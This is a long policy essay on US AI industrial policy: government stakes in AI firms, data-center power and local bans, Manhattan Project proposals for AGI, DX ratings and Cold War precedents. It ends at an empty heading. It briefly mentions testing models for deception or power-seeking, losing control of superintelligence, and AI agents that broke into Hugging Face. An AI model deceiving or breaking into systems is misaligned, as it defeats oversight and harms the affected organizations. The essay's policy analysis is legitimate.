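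In June 2026 Trump told reporters on Air Force One that "pieces" of AI companies could go to the public, making Americans partners in the industry. "It would make 'em rich," he said, as quoted in Mint's *Trump's AI wealth plan*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea with the administration in 2025, and the company proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026. In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to have a 50 percent stake.

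| Plan | Public share | How the government gets it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Nearly 10 percent | Converted subsidies into stock | Done in 2025 |
| Trump's idea for AI companies | 1 to 5 percent in early discussions | Companies would hand over stock voluntarily | No legal mechanism as of June 2026 |
| Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | 50 percent | A tax on large AI and computing companies | Introduced in June 2026 |

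Trump's version would give each American little money. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) puts OpenAI's value at about $850 billion. Five percent of that is $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each of 340 million Americans, who would receive it only if the government sold the shares. Ball's worry about lost economic standing is a serious argument for some form of shared ownership, but the fund would have to be much bigger to make a difference.

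Sanders's fund would be bigger, at $7 trillion, and would pay every citizen at least $1,000. The free-market R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026) objected that the bill would politicize the industry, force companies to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses, and cover firms as varied as Dell, Tesla and Waymo. It also argued that a tax on gross receipts would take money that OpenAI and Anthropic need for research, since neither was reliably profitable. But Mint described Sanders's plan as a one-time tax paid in stock, which would shrink the existing owners' share without taking cash from the company.

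R Street also rejects the milder versions, as does Alfredo Rodriguez, a Republican consultant, who called the Trump and Sanders plans "two sides of the same anti-capitalist coin" in the Washington Examiner's *Why both parties must step back to let AI innovate* (2026). He exaggerates, because a voluntary gift of 5 percent is very different from the compulsory transfer of half a company. But both plans would make the government a shareholder in companies it must also regulate. If federal testers found a dangerous flaw in a new OpenAI model, delaying its release could lower the value of the public's shares just before an election. Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also warned about the risks of state ownership, according to Investor.bg's *Тръмп даде сигнал за интерес на правителството към собственост в АІ компании*.

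The government's stake in Intel already creates this conflict of interest. The Commerce Department administers the chip subsidies that funded the stake and also decides whether Intel's competitors Nvidia and AMD may sell their chips abroad.

### The pledge and the Texas pause

Voters worry more about their electricity bills than about who owns OpenAI. On March 4, 2026, Trump had Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI sign the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to "build, bring, or buy" the new power supply their data centers need and to pay for grid upgrades. Power Magazine reported that they also agreed to pay for contracted power whether or not they use it. Without that agreement, a utility that built a plant for a data center would try to recover the money from households if the data center closed.

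The law firm McDermott's *7 tech giants pledge to self-supply power for data centers* (2026) describes the pledge as nonbinding. Companies that keep it may still push up bills, because a data center with its own gas plant competes with utilities for fuel and turbines. Colman, Miller and Long's *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge* (2026) reports that energy market experts also doubted the pledge would protect households.

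Congress has not made the promise enforceable. The House passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider charging data centers for the power they use, and Senate Republicans backed a similar Ratepayer Protection Act. But states could hold the required hearings and then change nothing, as *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) pointed out in American Journal News, a partisan Democratic outlet.

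On August 3, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered regulators to stop connecting data centers to the grid until they had audited every project in the queue. Developers had to disclose their owners, tax breaks, water and power use, and plans to limit noise and traffic, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). ERCOT postponed its study of the first large batch of projects and expected to finish the audit by December.

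The order probably still allowed data centers that run entirely on their own power and those in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Cobler (2026), in *Data center audit lacks specifics*, reported doubts that the audit would slow construction much. The pause was still a precautionary rule, though it applied to data centers rather than AI models.

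Trump called the pause "a mistake". A year earlier, Abbott had called Texas the "epicenter of AI development". Other Republicans were also changing their minds. *Trump touts data centers as Republicans try to pivot* (2026) cites a March Gallup poll in which 63 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats opposed a data center in their area. In November, Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wants an immediate moratorium on data centers.

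### The November ballot measures

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported a lower figure, 33 out of 45, from an incomplete count early the next morning, along with six more projected wins. Trackers differ on which measures to include, but they agree that the only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

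Many of the measures passed easily. In Ohio, 80 percent of voters in Trenton approved a ban on data centers above 25 megawatts, and 87 percent in Perry approved restrictions, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Activists put measures on the ballot where opposition was already strong, but the Gallup figures suggest that many other places would vote the same way.

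A 25-megawatt cap is high enough for ordinary data centers but too low for a frontier lab's data center. An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 25 megawatts could run about 20,000 chips if none of the power went to cooling. xAI's Colossus had about ten times as many chips in 2025.

The votes will have a delayed effect, because projects with permits can mostly continue. National Law Review adds that existing data centers may command higher rents because new ones will be harder to build. Companies that built early could therefore benefit from the restrictions.

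### Overriding a local refusal

Conservatives usually want land-use decisions made locally, but they also defend an owner's right to build. These principles conflict when a town bans data centers, so a conservative could reasonably support or oppose the ban.

A state that overrules one of its cities does not offend federalism in the constitutional sense, because cities get their powers from their states. Truthout's *As Cities Try to Regulate Data Centers* reports that West Virginia has passed a law limiting local control of data centers. Hallas (2026), in *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*, reported that a state senator promised to challenge the ban in San Marcos, the first Texas city to adopt one. *Reason* compares such laws to the state housing laws that stop towns from blocking apartments, but doubts they will help data centers much, because governors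 are joining the opposition. New York's Kathy Hochul, for example, ordered a one-year ban on large data centers.

The remaining option is for the federal government to override state and local decisions, as Congress did with some local zoning rules in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Overriding Abbott's pause would have been especially awkward for conservatives, because a Republican governor had imposed it and Texas runs its own grid largely outside federal regulation. More than 50 Republican state legislators had already objected in March to White House pressure over state AI bills, according to Mondaq's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge*.

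Using federal land avoids the legal problem, because the government is acting as an owner, but local opposition remains. Nearly 71 percent of Boulder City's voters voted against allowing data centers on a large area of city land, and the disputed federal site next door would expose residents to much the same noise and exhaust. The policy also may not last, because Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and several have proposed banning data centers on public land.

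The AGI argument could justify overriding local governments if their refusals kept the country from building enough computing power for its defense, but the evidence does not yet show that they do. The 500 localities with restrictions are about 2 percent of roughly 22,000 U.S. counties and municipalities, although they probably include many of the places with good power lines. Ohio alone still has more than 200 projects planned or under construction. As long as some towns are willing, Washington can offer them money and leave the others alone, which fits conservative federalism much better. Some towns will refuse anyway, as Boulder City did when it turned down an estimated $2.3 million a year.

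## Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AGI

Faster permits and federal land leave private companies in charge of building AGI. Some people want the government to fund or direct that work, and they usually name their plans after the Manhattan Project, the secret program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. At least three very different plans share the name.

| Proposal | Purpose | Role of the labs |
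|---|---|---|
| Hammond, May 2023 | Study dangerous AI before companies can afford to build it | Forced to cooperate, and to do their riskiest training in government data centers |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Keep superintelligence safe from China and under a chain of command | Gradually merged into a joint project with the government |
| US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, November 2024 | Build AGI before China does | Paid through federal contracts |

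Because the plans share a name, a writer can easily support one while describing another. An op-ed writer in the Las Vegas Review-Journal told conservatives that the Commission was right to want a Manhattan Project, but said the project should prioritize alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The Commission's recommendation had not mentioned alignment.

### Hammond's project for safety research

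Hammond proposed his version in an essay for Politico and detailed it a week later in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He wanted the government to compel the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a venture under the Energy Department or another civilian agency. They would disclose their plans in confidence and agree on common safety rules. The government would build data centers with no outside connection and use them to train models too expensive for any company to build profitably, including some it had reason to think were dangerous. Researchers could then check the models for deception or attempts to gain power, years before such models reached the market.

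He sorted AI research into tiers, as biologists do with laboratories that handle germs:

- **Green:** work that uses or extends existing models. Companies carry on as before.
- **Orange:** models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then the best available. Companies disclose their plans confidentially, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the weights secret.
- **Red:** the largest training runs. Companies may conduct them only in secure, government-owned data centers.

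Hammond's plan is strict for an opponent of precautionary rules. Read literally, the orange tier would have covered nearly every leading model since 2023 and stopped developers from publishing the weights. Hammond said the thresholds would have to change as the technology did. In the same piece he argued against licensing, which he thought would stifle open-source research without stopping criminals. But under his plan, a company that could train a model only inside a government building would still need the government's permission to train it.

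Hammond's best argument for public funding concerned interpretability, the study of how models work internally. OpenAI had recently used GPT-4 to write explanations of the 307,200 artificial neurons in GPT-2, a much older model, but only about 1,000 of them accounted for most of the behavior of the neuron they described. A company has little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that is easier to understand but less useful to customers, so the market will probably supply too little of this research.

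His financial argument is out of date. He put the cost of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in current dollars and that of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million, and concluded that several billion dollars would give the government an early look at what was coming. Five companies together expected to spend over $700 billion on American data centers in 2026, which is more than $24 billion every two weeks. A government lab could still do valuable safety research on that budget, but it would not be years ahead of the industry.

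Hammond recognized that the project might accidentally create an uncontrollable superintelligence. If control was as hard as the pessimists believed, he wrote, "we're either dead anyway" or the project would find solid evidence for shutting AI research down. This reasoning works only if somebody else would soon have built the same system, because a publicly funded project that brought it forward by several years would have caused the danger it was supposed to study.

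### Aschenbrenner's gradual merger

In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would be running an AGI program by 2027 or 2028. He said he was mainly describing what would happen, though he clearly thought no startup should control superintelligence. He thought the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with contractors such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture that labs and cloud companies would enter more or less voluntarily. He did not expect soldiers to seize the labs, but he did expect the core researchers to move to a secure site and Congress to approve trillions of dollars for chips and power.

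If superintelligence is as powerful as Aschenbrenner believes, its owner will have to protect it from foreign spies and make dangerous decisions quickly. He would rather have a president and generals do this than a chief executive accountable to a company board. But his plan would give the president direct control of the same obedient machines that he fears in the hands of a dictator. A private lab at least has to persuade the government to cooperate before it can use force against anyone.

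By December 2026 the government had bought into Intel, discussed a stake in OpenAI and created the Super Intelligence Force, but the labs still competed with one another and owned their models. Events had moved partly in the direction he predicted, and his prediction could still come true. According to the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, six professional forecasters and five policy experts convened by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy disagreed significantly about the government's role in advanced AI. The column favored the model of Operation Warp Speed, the government's 2020 program to speed up Covid vaccines.

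### The Commission's race to AGI

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China. Its 12 members unanimously approved the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published that November. The first of their 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They listed two specific actions:

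- Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others".
- Congress would direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

Congress normally provides money a year at a time. A contract that runs for several years lets a supplier borrow money and build a factory knowing it has a buyer. The Commission did not say how much Congress should spend. It also did not settle what the country would be buying, since it defined AGI both as a system "as good as or better than" humans and as one that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A company could meet the lower standard years before the higher one.

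Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the data company Palantir, defended the plan by saying that "China is racing towards AGI". Tong also quoted him in the Reuters story *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* as saying that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. He suggested that the program might speed up permits for data centers, which would hardly require an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

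Commissioner Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the program would work through "contract vehicles with AI companies", as the wartime project and the moon landings had. He thought the United States should assume that China could surprise it at any time, rather than wait for intelligence agencies to report that the United States had fallen behind. When the interviewer asked whether humans might lose control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" and said he would rather the United States had the technology than China. That is a poor answer, because if neither government can control the system, it matters much less which one builds it. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, worried more about complacency than about a lack of regulation.

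The newsletter Transformer disputed Helberg's claim about China, citing the journalist Garrison Lovely, and added that Helberg was close to OpenAI's Sam Altman and wanted influence with Trump. His connections do not make him wrong. The weak evidence for his claim matters more, because an American crash program meant to win a race with China could persuade Beijing to start one.

### What a DX rating does

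Under the Defense Production Act, the Pentagon can attach one of two priority ratings to an order. A company must put "DO" orders ahead of ordinary commercial ones if it cannot otherwise deliver on time, and "DX" orders ahead of both. Suppose the Pentagon ordered 50,000 AI chips from Nvidia with a DX rating. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024) explains what would follow:

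1. Nvidia would have ten working days to accept or reject the order in writing. With limited exceptions it would have to accept, even from a customer it had never dealt with.
2. If it had too few chips for everyone, it would make other customers wait. The Act would protect it if they claimed damages for the delay.
3. It would put the same rating on its own orders for the parts it needed from suppliers in the United States, and those suppliers would do the same.

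The Pentagon would still have to pay. A supplier may not charge more than it would for a comparable order, except to cover the extra cost of meeting the delivery date. The rating does not let officials confiscate property or compel a company to make something it does not already supply. According to slides from the contractor General Dynamics Mission Systems, the system also does not cover energy. A DX rating could therefore probably help the project get a transformer sooner, but not electricity.

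Most important for AI, a DX rating has no legal force abroad. Nvidia's main manufacturer, TSMC, would have to honor it at its Arizona factory but could ignore it in Taiwan. The rating would therefore put the government first in line for Nvidia's chips but would do little to increase how many are made.

Only the secretary of defense or a deputy can approve a DX rating, and they use it sparingly. A list from the Department of Defense (2022) contains 16 programs, mostly nuclear forces, missile defense and presidential aircraft. The Commission wanted to add a whole "ecosystem", which might include everything from memory chips to cooling pumps. All DX orders have equal priority, so a data center's order could then delay a part for a nuclear missile. Inside Defense reported that the Pentagon once had this problem and took more than a dozen weapons programs off the list, leaving seven, to protect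 the most urgent ones.

Libertarians object to the Act itself. In *The Defense Production Act*, a Cato Institute essay, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense to turn the Act into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. Adding an "AI ecosystem" would stretch that meaning much further.

### Ball's questions for the Commission

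Ball replied within days in Hyperdimensional. He suspected that some commissioners had inserted the recommendation to test the public's reaction, because as far as he could tell, "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in the nearly 800-page report. He also thought the style was out of place, quoting a phrase about AGI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds". MeriTalk quoted the same wording, but the Commission's published summary uses "surpass", so "usurp" may have been a slip.

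Ball described the DX rating as close to "command-and-control powers" over anything the project needed, including existing chips in American data centers and every lab's models. This is somewhat overstated, because a lab that used a model only internally could argue that it did not supply the model to anyone and so did not have to sell it. But he was right that the government could take a very large share of the computing power that companies sell.

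He objected mainly to comparing AGI to a bomb. Electricity and computers made modern armies possible but are not weapons, and he asked whether anyone would want a Manhattan Project for electricity. The drones and targeting systems discussed in the report did not obviously need enormous general-purpose models. The comparison with electricity suits AI that gradually improves logistics, office work and factories, but not the superhuman hacking that Aschenbrenner had in mind.

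Ball also asked whether AGI would need data centers costing $100 billion or more, and later events have counted against this part of his argument more than any other. AI companies had found "scaling laws", which predict how a model improves with more data, computing power and size. Improvement here means a lower "cross-entropy loss", which is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Each further reduction in the loss costs far more than the last. Ball expected the next generation of large models to disappoint people, and doubted that a lower loss would by itself produce insights of genius.

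Ball underestimated both the spending and the results. The same five companies plan to spend an average of $140 billion each in 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could do far more than the chatbots of 2024, and in February 2026 he wrote that AI was helping to build its successors. He was right, however, to take reasoning models such as o1 seriously as another route to progress. He thought they would need data centers near large cities, but a short transmission delay hardly matters when an agent works for hours.

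The spending also makes it harder for the Commission to say what the government would add, which was another of his questions. In 2024 a supporter could say that only the federal government could afford the data centers.

He then asked who would lead the project and choose its technical approach, since the leading labs had different ideas about how to reach AGI. Merging them would create legal and personal conflicts, and the government was pursuing antitrust cases against some of the same companies. The Manhattan Project dealt with technical uncertainty by trying several ways of producing bomb fuel at once. An AGI project could pay every leading lab to follow its own plan, but the labs were already doing that with private money.

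Ball asked whether the many foreign citizens at these labs could take part. The wartime project depended on foreign scientists. Enrico Fermi, who led the work on the first nuclear reactor, was legally an enemy alien for part of that time. The project also admitted Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team who passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. A modern project that excluded all foreigners to keep out spies like Fuchs would also lose scientists like Fermi. Ball noted that even if the project admitted foreigners, the military might keep the finished AGI for itself and a few partners.

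Finally, Ball doubted that America would win a race run by governments. He quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought China could build a gigawatt data center in six months and fill it with a million of Nvidia's H20 chips. China does build power plants faster than America, but a million H20s have only about the total processing performance of 150,000 H200s, fewer than xAI had in one data center by mid-2025. Ball's warning applies better to a long race, in which China could build up its own chip industry.

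### The risk of sabotage

A government project could also provoke an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that a rival would not wait for the United States to gain permanent dominance. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'* (Nolan, 2025) reported their warning that the approach could backfire. China might begin with cyberattacks on the project and, if those failed, bomb its data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected each great power to be able to disrupt the other's bid for superintelligence in this way, and called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

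This objection uses Aschenbrenner's own premise that a lead could let one country disarm another. On that premise, the country that is behind has a strong reason to act before it can be disarmed. One way to act is through the supply chain. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that a project using existing suppliers could install Chinese-made components with hidden means of surveillance or sabotage, and that bringing production home would take years.

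One reply is that China would have the same motive to attack a private lab on the verge of superintelligence as a government project, and the lab would be easier to attack. A government site would have better defenses, and bombing it would risk war with the United States. Saboteurs would also need to know how close the project was to success and do damage that its engineers could not quickly repair, which is difficult if the engineers keep copies of the model at several sites. Leaving AGI to companies therefore does not remove the danger, but this does not justify announcing a race, since a public promise to win could convince Beijing that sabotage was necessary.

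### How the 1940s project differed

At its peak, the Manhattan Project used about 0.4 percent of the country's annual economic output, whereas the five companies' data-center spending for 2026 is more than 2 percent. The federal government had to fund the bomb because no private investor would have, but AI companies have had no such trouble raising money.

The Manhattan Project was also much more secret than AI research. Most of the more than 100,000 people who worked on it did not know what they were making. The Los Alamos laboratory produced a working bomb in less than three years, according to Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*. Despite this secrecy, the Soviet Union stole the design and tested a close copy in 1949. AI labs sell access to their models and have published many of their earlier methods, so a secret project would start with competitors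 who already know roughly how to build such models.

The US government was the only buyer of the atomic bomb, whereas frontier labs have millions of customers. Their payments help finance research, and their use of the models exposes faults that testers missed. If officials used DX ratings to divert chips from commercial services, they would reduce the labs' income and then have to replace it with public money or accept slower progress.

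Kuiken was right that the Manhattan Project relied on private contractors. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, for a profit of one dollar. But the government owned the plant and the plutonium, whereas AI companies own their models and most of the computers that run them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that the state plays only a small part in AI, unlike in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. Reversing this by buying the companies would be expensive. OpenAI alone is valued at about $850 billion, 35 times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

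### The Genesis Mission

In 2025 the Energy Department, which runs the laboratories that grew out of the Manhattan Project, called on social media for a "new Manhattan Project" to win the AI race. Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* objected that the original was a warning about putting science in the service of state power. Trump made the same comparison when he launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, but the program is quite different from the one the Commission wanted.

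The Genesis Mission is meant to speed up scientific research with AI rather than to build AGI. The executive order required the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories in a single platform, where researchers could train models and AI agents for fields such as fusion energy, biotechnology and new materials. The department had 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them.

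The order provided no money and made the work depend on congressional appropriations. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million in investments for the mission, about one seventy-fifth of the cost Hammond gave for the Manhattan Project. That month, 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed agreements to collaborate.

Much of the computing power is to come from partnerships with companies. A month before the order, Nvidia and Oracle had agreed to help build Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Solstice would be very large for a public science machine, but it would not put the government ahead of the frontier labs. Colossus already had about twice as many chips, though of an older generation.

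The Genesis Mission most resembles the part of Hammond's plan that would have given outside researchers powerful computers. It does not include his safety tiers or compel any company to take part. It is easier to defend than a race to AGI, because better tools for studying fusion or materials would be useful no matter when AGI arrives.

The administration has also used the Defense Production Act, but mainly to finance energy. On April 20, 2026, Trump authorized the Energy Department to offer loans, purchase commitments and other support to five parts of the energy industry, including makers of grid equipment. According to Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action*, he waived the Act's usual conditions, including notice to Congress and findings about cost-effectiveness. The department can therefore move quickly, but Congress will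 have less chance to question a bad investment before the money is committed.

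## Cold War and Hamiltonian precedents

People on the right who want the state to help build AI cite the Manhattan Project, among other precedents. Oren Cass, the founder of American Compass, a think tank that promotes industrial policy to conservatives, explains why this history matters to them in *When That's How It's Always Been Done Is a Winning Argument*. He describes telling a donor that American industry cannot win a free-market contest against subsidized Chinese companies. The donor answered that the country should not "beat China by becoming more like China". Cass replied that industrial policy is an American tradition, and that the country's growth under it creates a "rebuttable presumption" in its favor. Whether that presumption holds for AI depends on how closely AI companies resemble the industries the government helped in the past.

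### Hamilton's bounties and duties

Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, sent his "Report on the Subject of Manufactures" to the House of Representatives in 1791. He wanted American workshops to compete with older European ones, some of which received subsidies. Hamilton thought bounties, which are payments to domestic producers, were in some ways the best method, because they encourage production without making goods scarcer or more expensive. He also calculated that a 1 percent duty on foreign goods helps domestic producers as much as a 2 percent one if the government spends the proceeds on a bounty, since the duty raises the foreign price and the bounty lowers the domestic producer's costs.

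Cass quotes Hamilton's claim that "the public purse must supply the deficiency of private resource" in an essay about manufacturing in general that does not mention AI. But American Compass, FAI and two other groups published *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* (Yu, Ruiz and colleagues, 2025), which proposes "special compute zones" and conditional export controls on AI chips alongside plans for shipyards and minerals. One of its editors, Julius Krein, also edits American Affairs, a journal that favors industrial policy. According to The Freeman's *Alexander Hamilton's Contradictions*, Vice President Vance has approvingly described the Republican Party as moving away from the economist Milton Friedman and toward Hamilton.

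Hamilton was writing about a new country with little capital or industry, and Cafe Hayek's *On Alexander Hamilton's Report on Manufactures* (2026), a free-market critique, notes that he confined his case for protection to such countries. His argument for bounties does not fit American AI labs, which already lead the world and have plenty of private money, but it fits chip factories better. Hamilton remembered the shortages of the Revolutionary War and wanted the nation to "possess within itself all the essentials of national supply", including the means of defense. American labs depend on chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, and the same reasoning supports a subsidy for a factory in Arizona.

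Thompson argues in *Trump's AI Policy Is Indefensible* that the administration's AI policy is the opposite of its trade policy "in every way". Hamilton might have seen less of a contradiction, because he recommended letting manufacturers import raw materials duty-free, and a lab importing chips for a data center is in much the same position.

The economic historian Douglas Irwin found in *The Aftermath of Hamilton's "Report on Manufactures"* that Congress passed nearly all of Hamilton's tariff proposals in early 1792 but did not support his proposed bounties. The tradition Cass appeals to therefore began with tariffs, whereas the help on offer to AI companies is mostly land, loans and faster permits. The land grants that Congress later gave the railroads are a closer precedent for that help.

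Free-market writers reply that protected industries come to depend on protection. A company whose profits depend on a subsidy has good reason to spend money on keeping it. Hamilton himself thought bounties for long-established industries were almost always "of questionable policy", but he relied on Congress to end them. Republicans kept tariffs high into the 1930s, as Bunk's *The Rise of the Tech Hamiltonians* recounts, decades after American manufacturing had overtaken Britain's.

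Mises Wire's *The Hamiltonian AI Curse* (2026) argues that AI companies are using federal land, subsidized energy and military backing to make their survival a national interest, so that taxpayers will have to cover their losses. It cites leaked accounts in which OpenAI lost $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion. OpenAI's investors have borne those losses so far, and the essay does not identify a bailout. Still, the incentive it describes is real and would grow stronger if the government owned part of OpenAI.

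### Apollo and the Genesis Mission

The Trump administration itself compares its AI program to the moon landings. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) described the mission as "inspired by the legacy of the Apollo Program". Science adviser Michael Kratsios called it the "largest marshaling of the federal government's scientific apparatus since the Apollo Project", according to the American Institute of Physics.

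If Kratsios meant money, he was wrong. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reported commitments of that amount in July from more than 15 agencies. Apollo had cost about $26 billion by 1973, or well over $250 billion in today's money, and Operation Warp Speed committed more than $10 billion in 2020. Kratsios may have meant the number of laboratories and datasets involved, which is harder to check.

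Apollo also had a goal that anyone could verify, and NASA had to pay for it because nobody else would. The parts of the Genesis Mission that fund fusion or basic materials science are similar, since a company may wait decades for a return. A race to AGI is different because it has many private investors and no agreed way to tell when the goal has been reached.

### Chips, DARPA and Sematech

The early chip industry is a better example of what a government can do as a customer. Wells King, then American Compass's research director, called its subsidized origins "Silicon Valley's Public Garages", according to Politico. In 1962 the federal government bought every integrated circuit that American companies sold, mainly for missiles and the Apollo guidance computer. Manufacturers learned to make chips more cheaply by filling these orders. The average price fell from about $50 to a little over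 $2 by 1968, when the government's share of sales had dropped to 37 percent.

Frontier labs already have customers, so the government cannot be the main early customer for AI in general. It could still fill that role for products with less commercial demand, such as a model that can be proven to have no hidden instructions.

Benson Pham, a political science student, has made one of the most explicit proposals to build AGI on a Cold War model. In *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay in the Hamiltonian Journal, he calls for a National AGI Consortium with the "structural disciplines of SEMATECH and the operational philosophy of DARPA". A student's essay is weak evidence of what Republican officials will do, but better-placed writers use the same history. Cass cites Reagan's chip consortium, Sematech, and Yu and colleagues trace computer-controlled machine tools to joint research by the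 Air Force and MIT.

The Pentagon created the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. DARPA has no laboratories. Its program managers, who serve for three to five years, choose a problem and pay competing companies and universities to work on it. The agency paid for much of the early academic research on AI. The AI Now Institute, which is not a conservative group, adds in *AI Nationalisms Chapter 1* (2024) that public support for chips was also crucial to the field.

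Pham lists DARPA's successes, such as the internet and GPS, but leaves out its earlier attempt at machine intelligence. Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly in response to a similar Japanese program. The agency wanted machines that could see, reason and understand speech. The research produced useful parts but fell far short of that goal. DARPA's method is good at finding out whether an idea works, but it doesn't guarantee that the country will win a race.

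Sematech was a consortium of 14 American chipmakers, formed in 1987 because Japanese companies were taking over the market. The Pentagon paid half of its $200 million annual budget and the members paid the rest. The members set the research agenda, and Sematech could not sell chips in competition with them. Its board voted in 1994 to stop taking federal money after the 1996 fiscal year, by which time the government had contributed about $870 million.

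Pham attributes the recovery of the American chip industry directly to Sematech. Sematech probably helped, but in the same years American companies moved from memory chips to more profitable processors, South Korean companies undercut Japan in memory, and the US government pressed Japan into a trade agreement on chips. These causes are hard to separate.

Pham's consortium would speed up permits, share government computers and pay for research that no single company has enough reason to fund, including interpretability and evaluation methods. Sematech's annual budget would be roughly half a billion dollars today, which could make a real difference to such research. The comparison with Sematech is sound for this research because competitors would share the results. Pham does not ask the government to match private spending on AI data centers the way the Pentagon matched what Sematech's members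 paid. That would cost more than $700 billion a year, which is most of the defense budget.

Pham's plan for ending the consortium is less convincing. He wants Congress to decide every five years whether to renew it, but he also wants to spread its work among power-producing states, defense contractors and research universities so that their representatives will defend it. He cites the tariffs and rail grants that survived for two generations in this way. A program designed to have defenders in most states is unlikely to expire on schedule.

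Hammond criticized this method of building programs in an interview with the policy newsletter Statecraft, citing a federal program that provides infant formula to about half of American mothers. Each state gives one manufacturer an exclusive contract, which creates a local lobby against repeal. He blamed this design for the severe formula shortage during the pandemic. He said the approach works only when "nothing is changing", which people who expect AGI cannot assume.

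### Hammond on federal science funding

In *The State of U.S. Science and Technology*, Hammond (2025) told the House science committee in February that federal research funding was "indispensable". He said leadership in science and technology had been a "cornerstone" of the country's economic and national security since the Cold War. He did not ask for a return to Cold War budgets. Federal research spending is near a low as a share of the economy, but he said that after inflation it was ten times higher than in his parents' generation and was producing less and less.

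Hammond blamed bureaucracy for much of the decline. Lead researchers spend more than 40 percent of their time on administration, and 2 percent of the institutions funded by the National Institutes of Health receive 53 percent of its research project grants. That concentration is weak evidence of favoritism, because the largest universities also employ the most scientists. Hammond wanted to move money from universities to independent organizations such as the Arc Institute in California, which gives scientists several years of funding without conditions. He also suggested training scientific models on the Energy Department's data and having AI agents run automated laboratories. The Genesis Mission adopted much the same idea nine months later.

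Around the time of the hearing, Hammond wrote on social media that the National Science Foundation could be ten times as effective with a tenth of its staff, given "the right people and smarter approaches", as AIP reported. This fits awkwardly with the DARPA model, which depends on expert officials who know their projects well. With a tenth of the staff and the same budget, each official would have to oversee ten times as much money.

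He makes a stronger case that reform is difficult. He told Statecraft that if the government attempted the Manhattan Project today, "there would be like a thousand requests for proposals". His example was the Endless Frontier Act, a plan to put $100 billion into applied research through a new branch of the National Science Foundation. University presidents and former heads of the foundation campaigned against it, and Congress passed a much weaker version.

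Hammond also suggested that the government's AI testing institute offer voluntary audits of models, since its "seal of approval" would help American companies sell them abroad. Hamilton recommended federal inspection of exports for the same reason. He had seen inspections build the reputation of some states' flour and lumber.

### Export controls against the Soviet bloc

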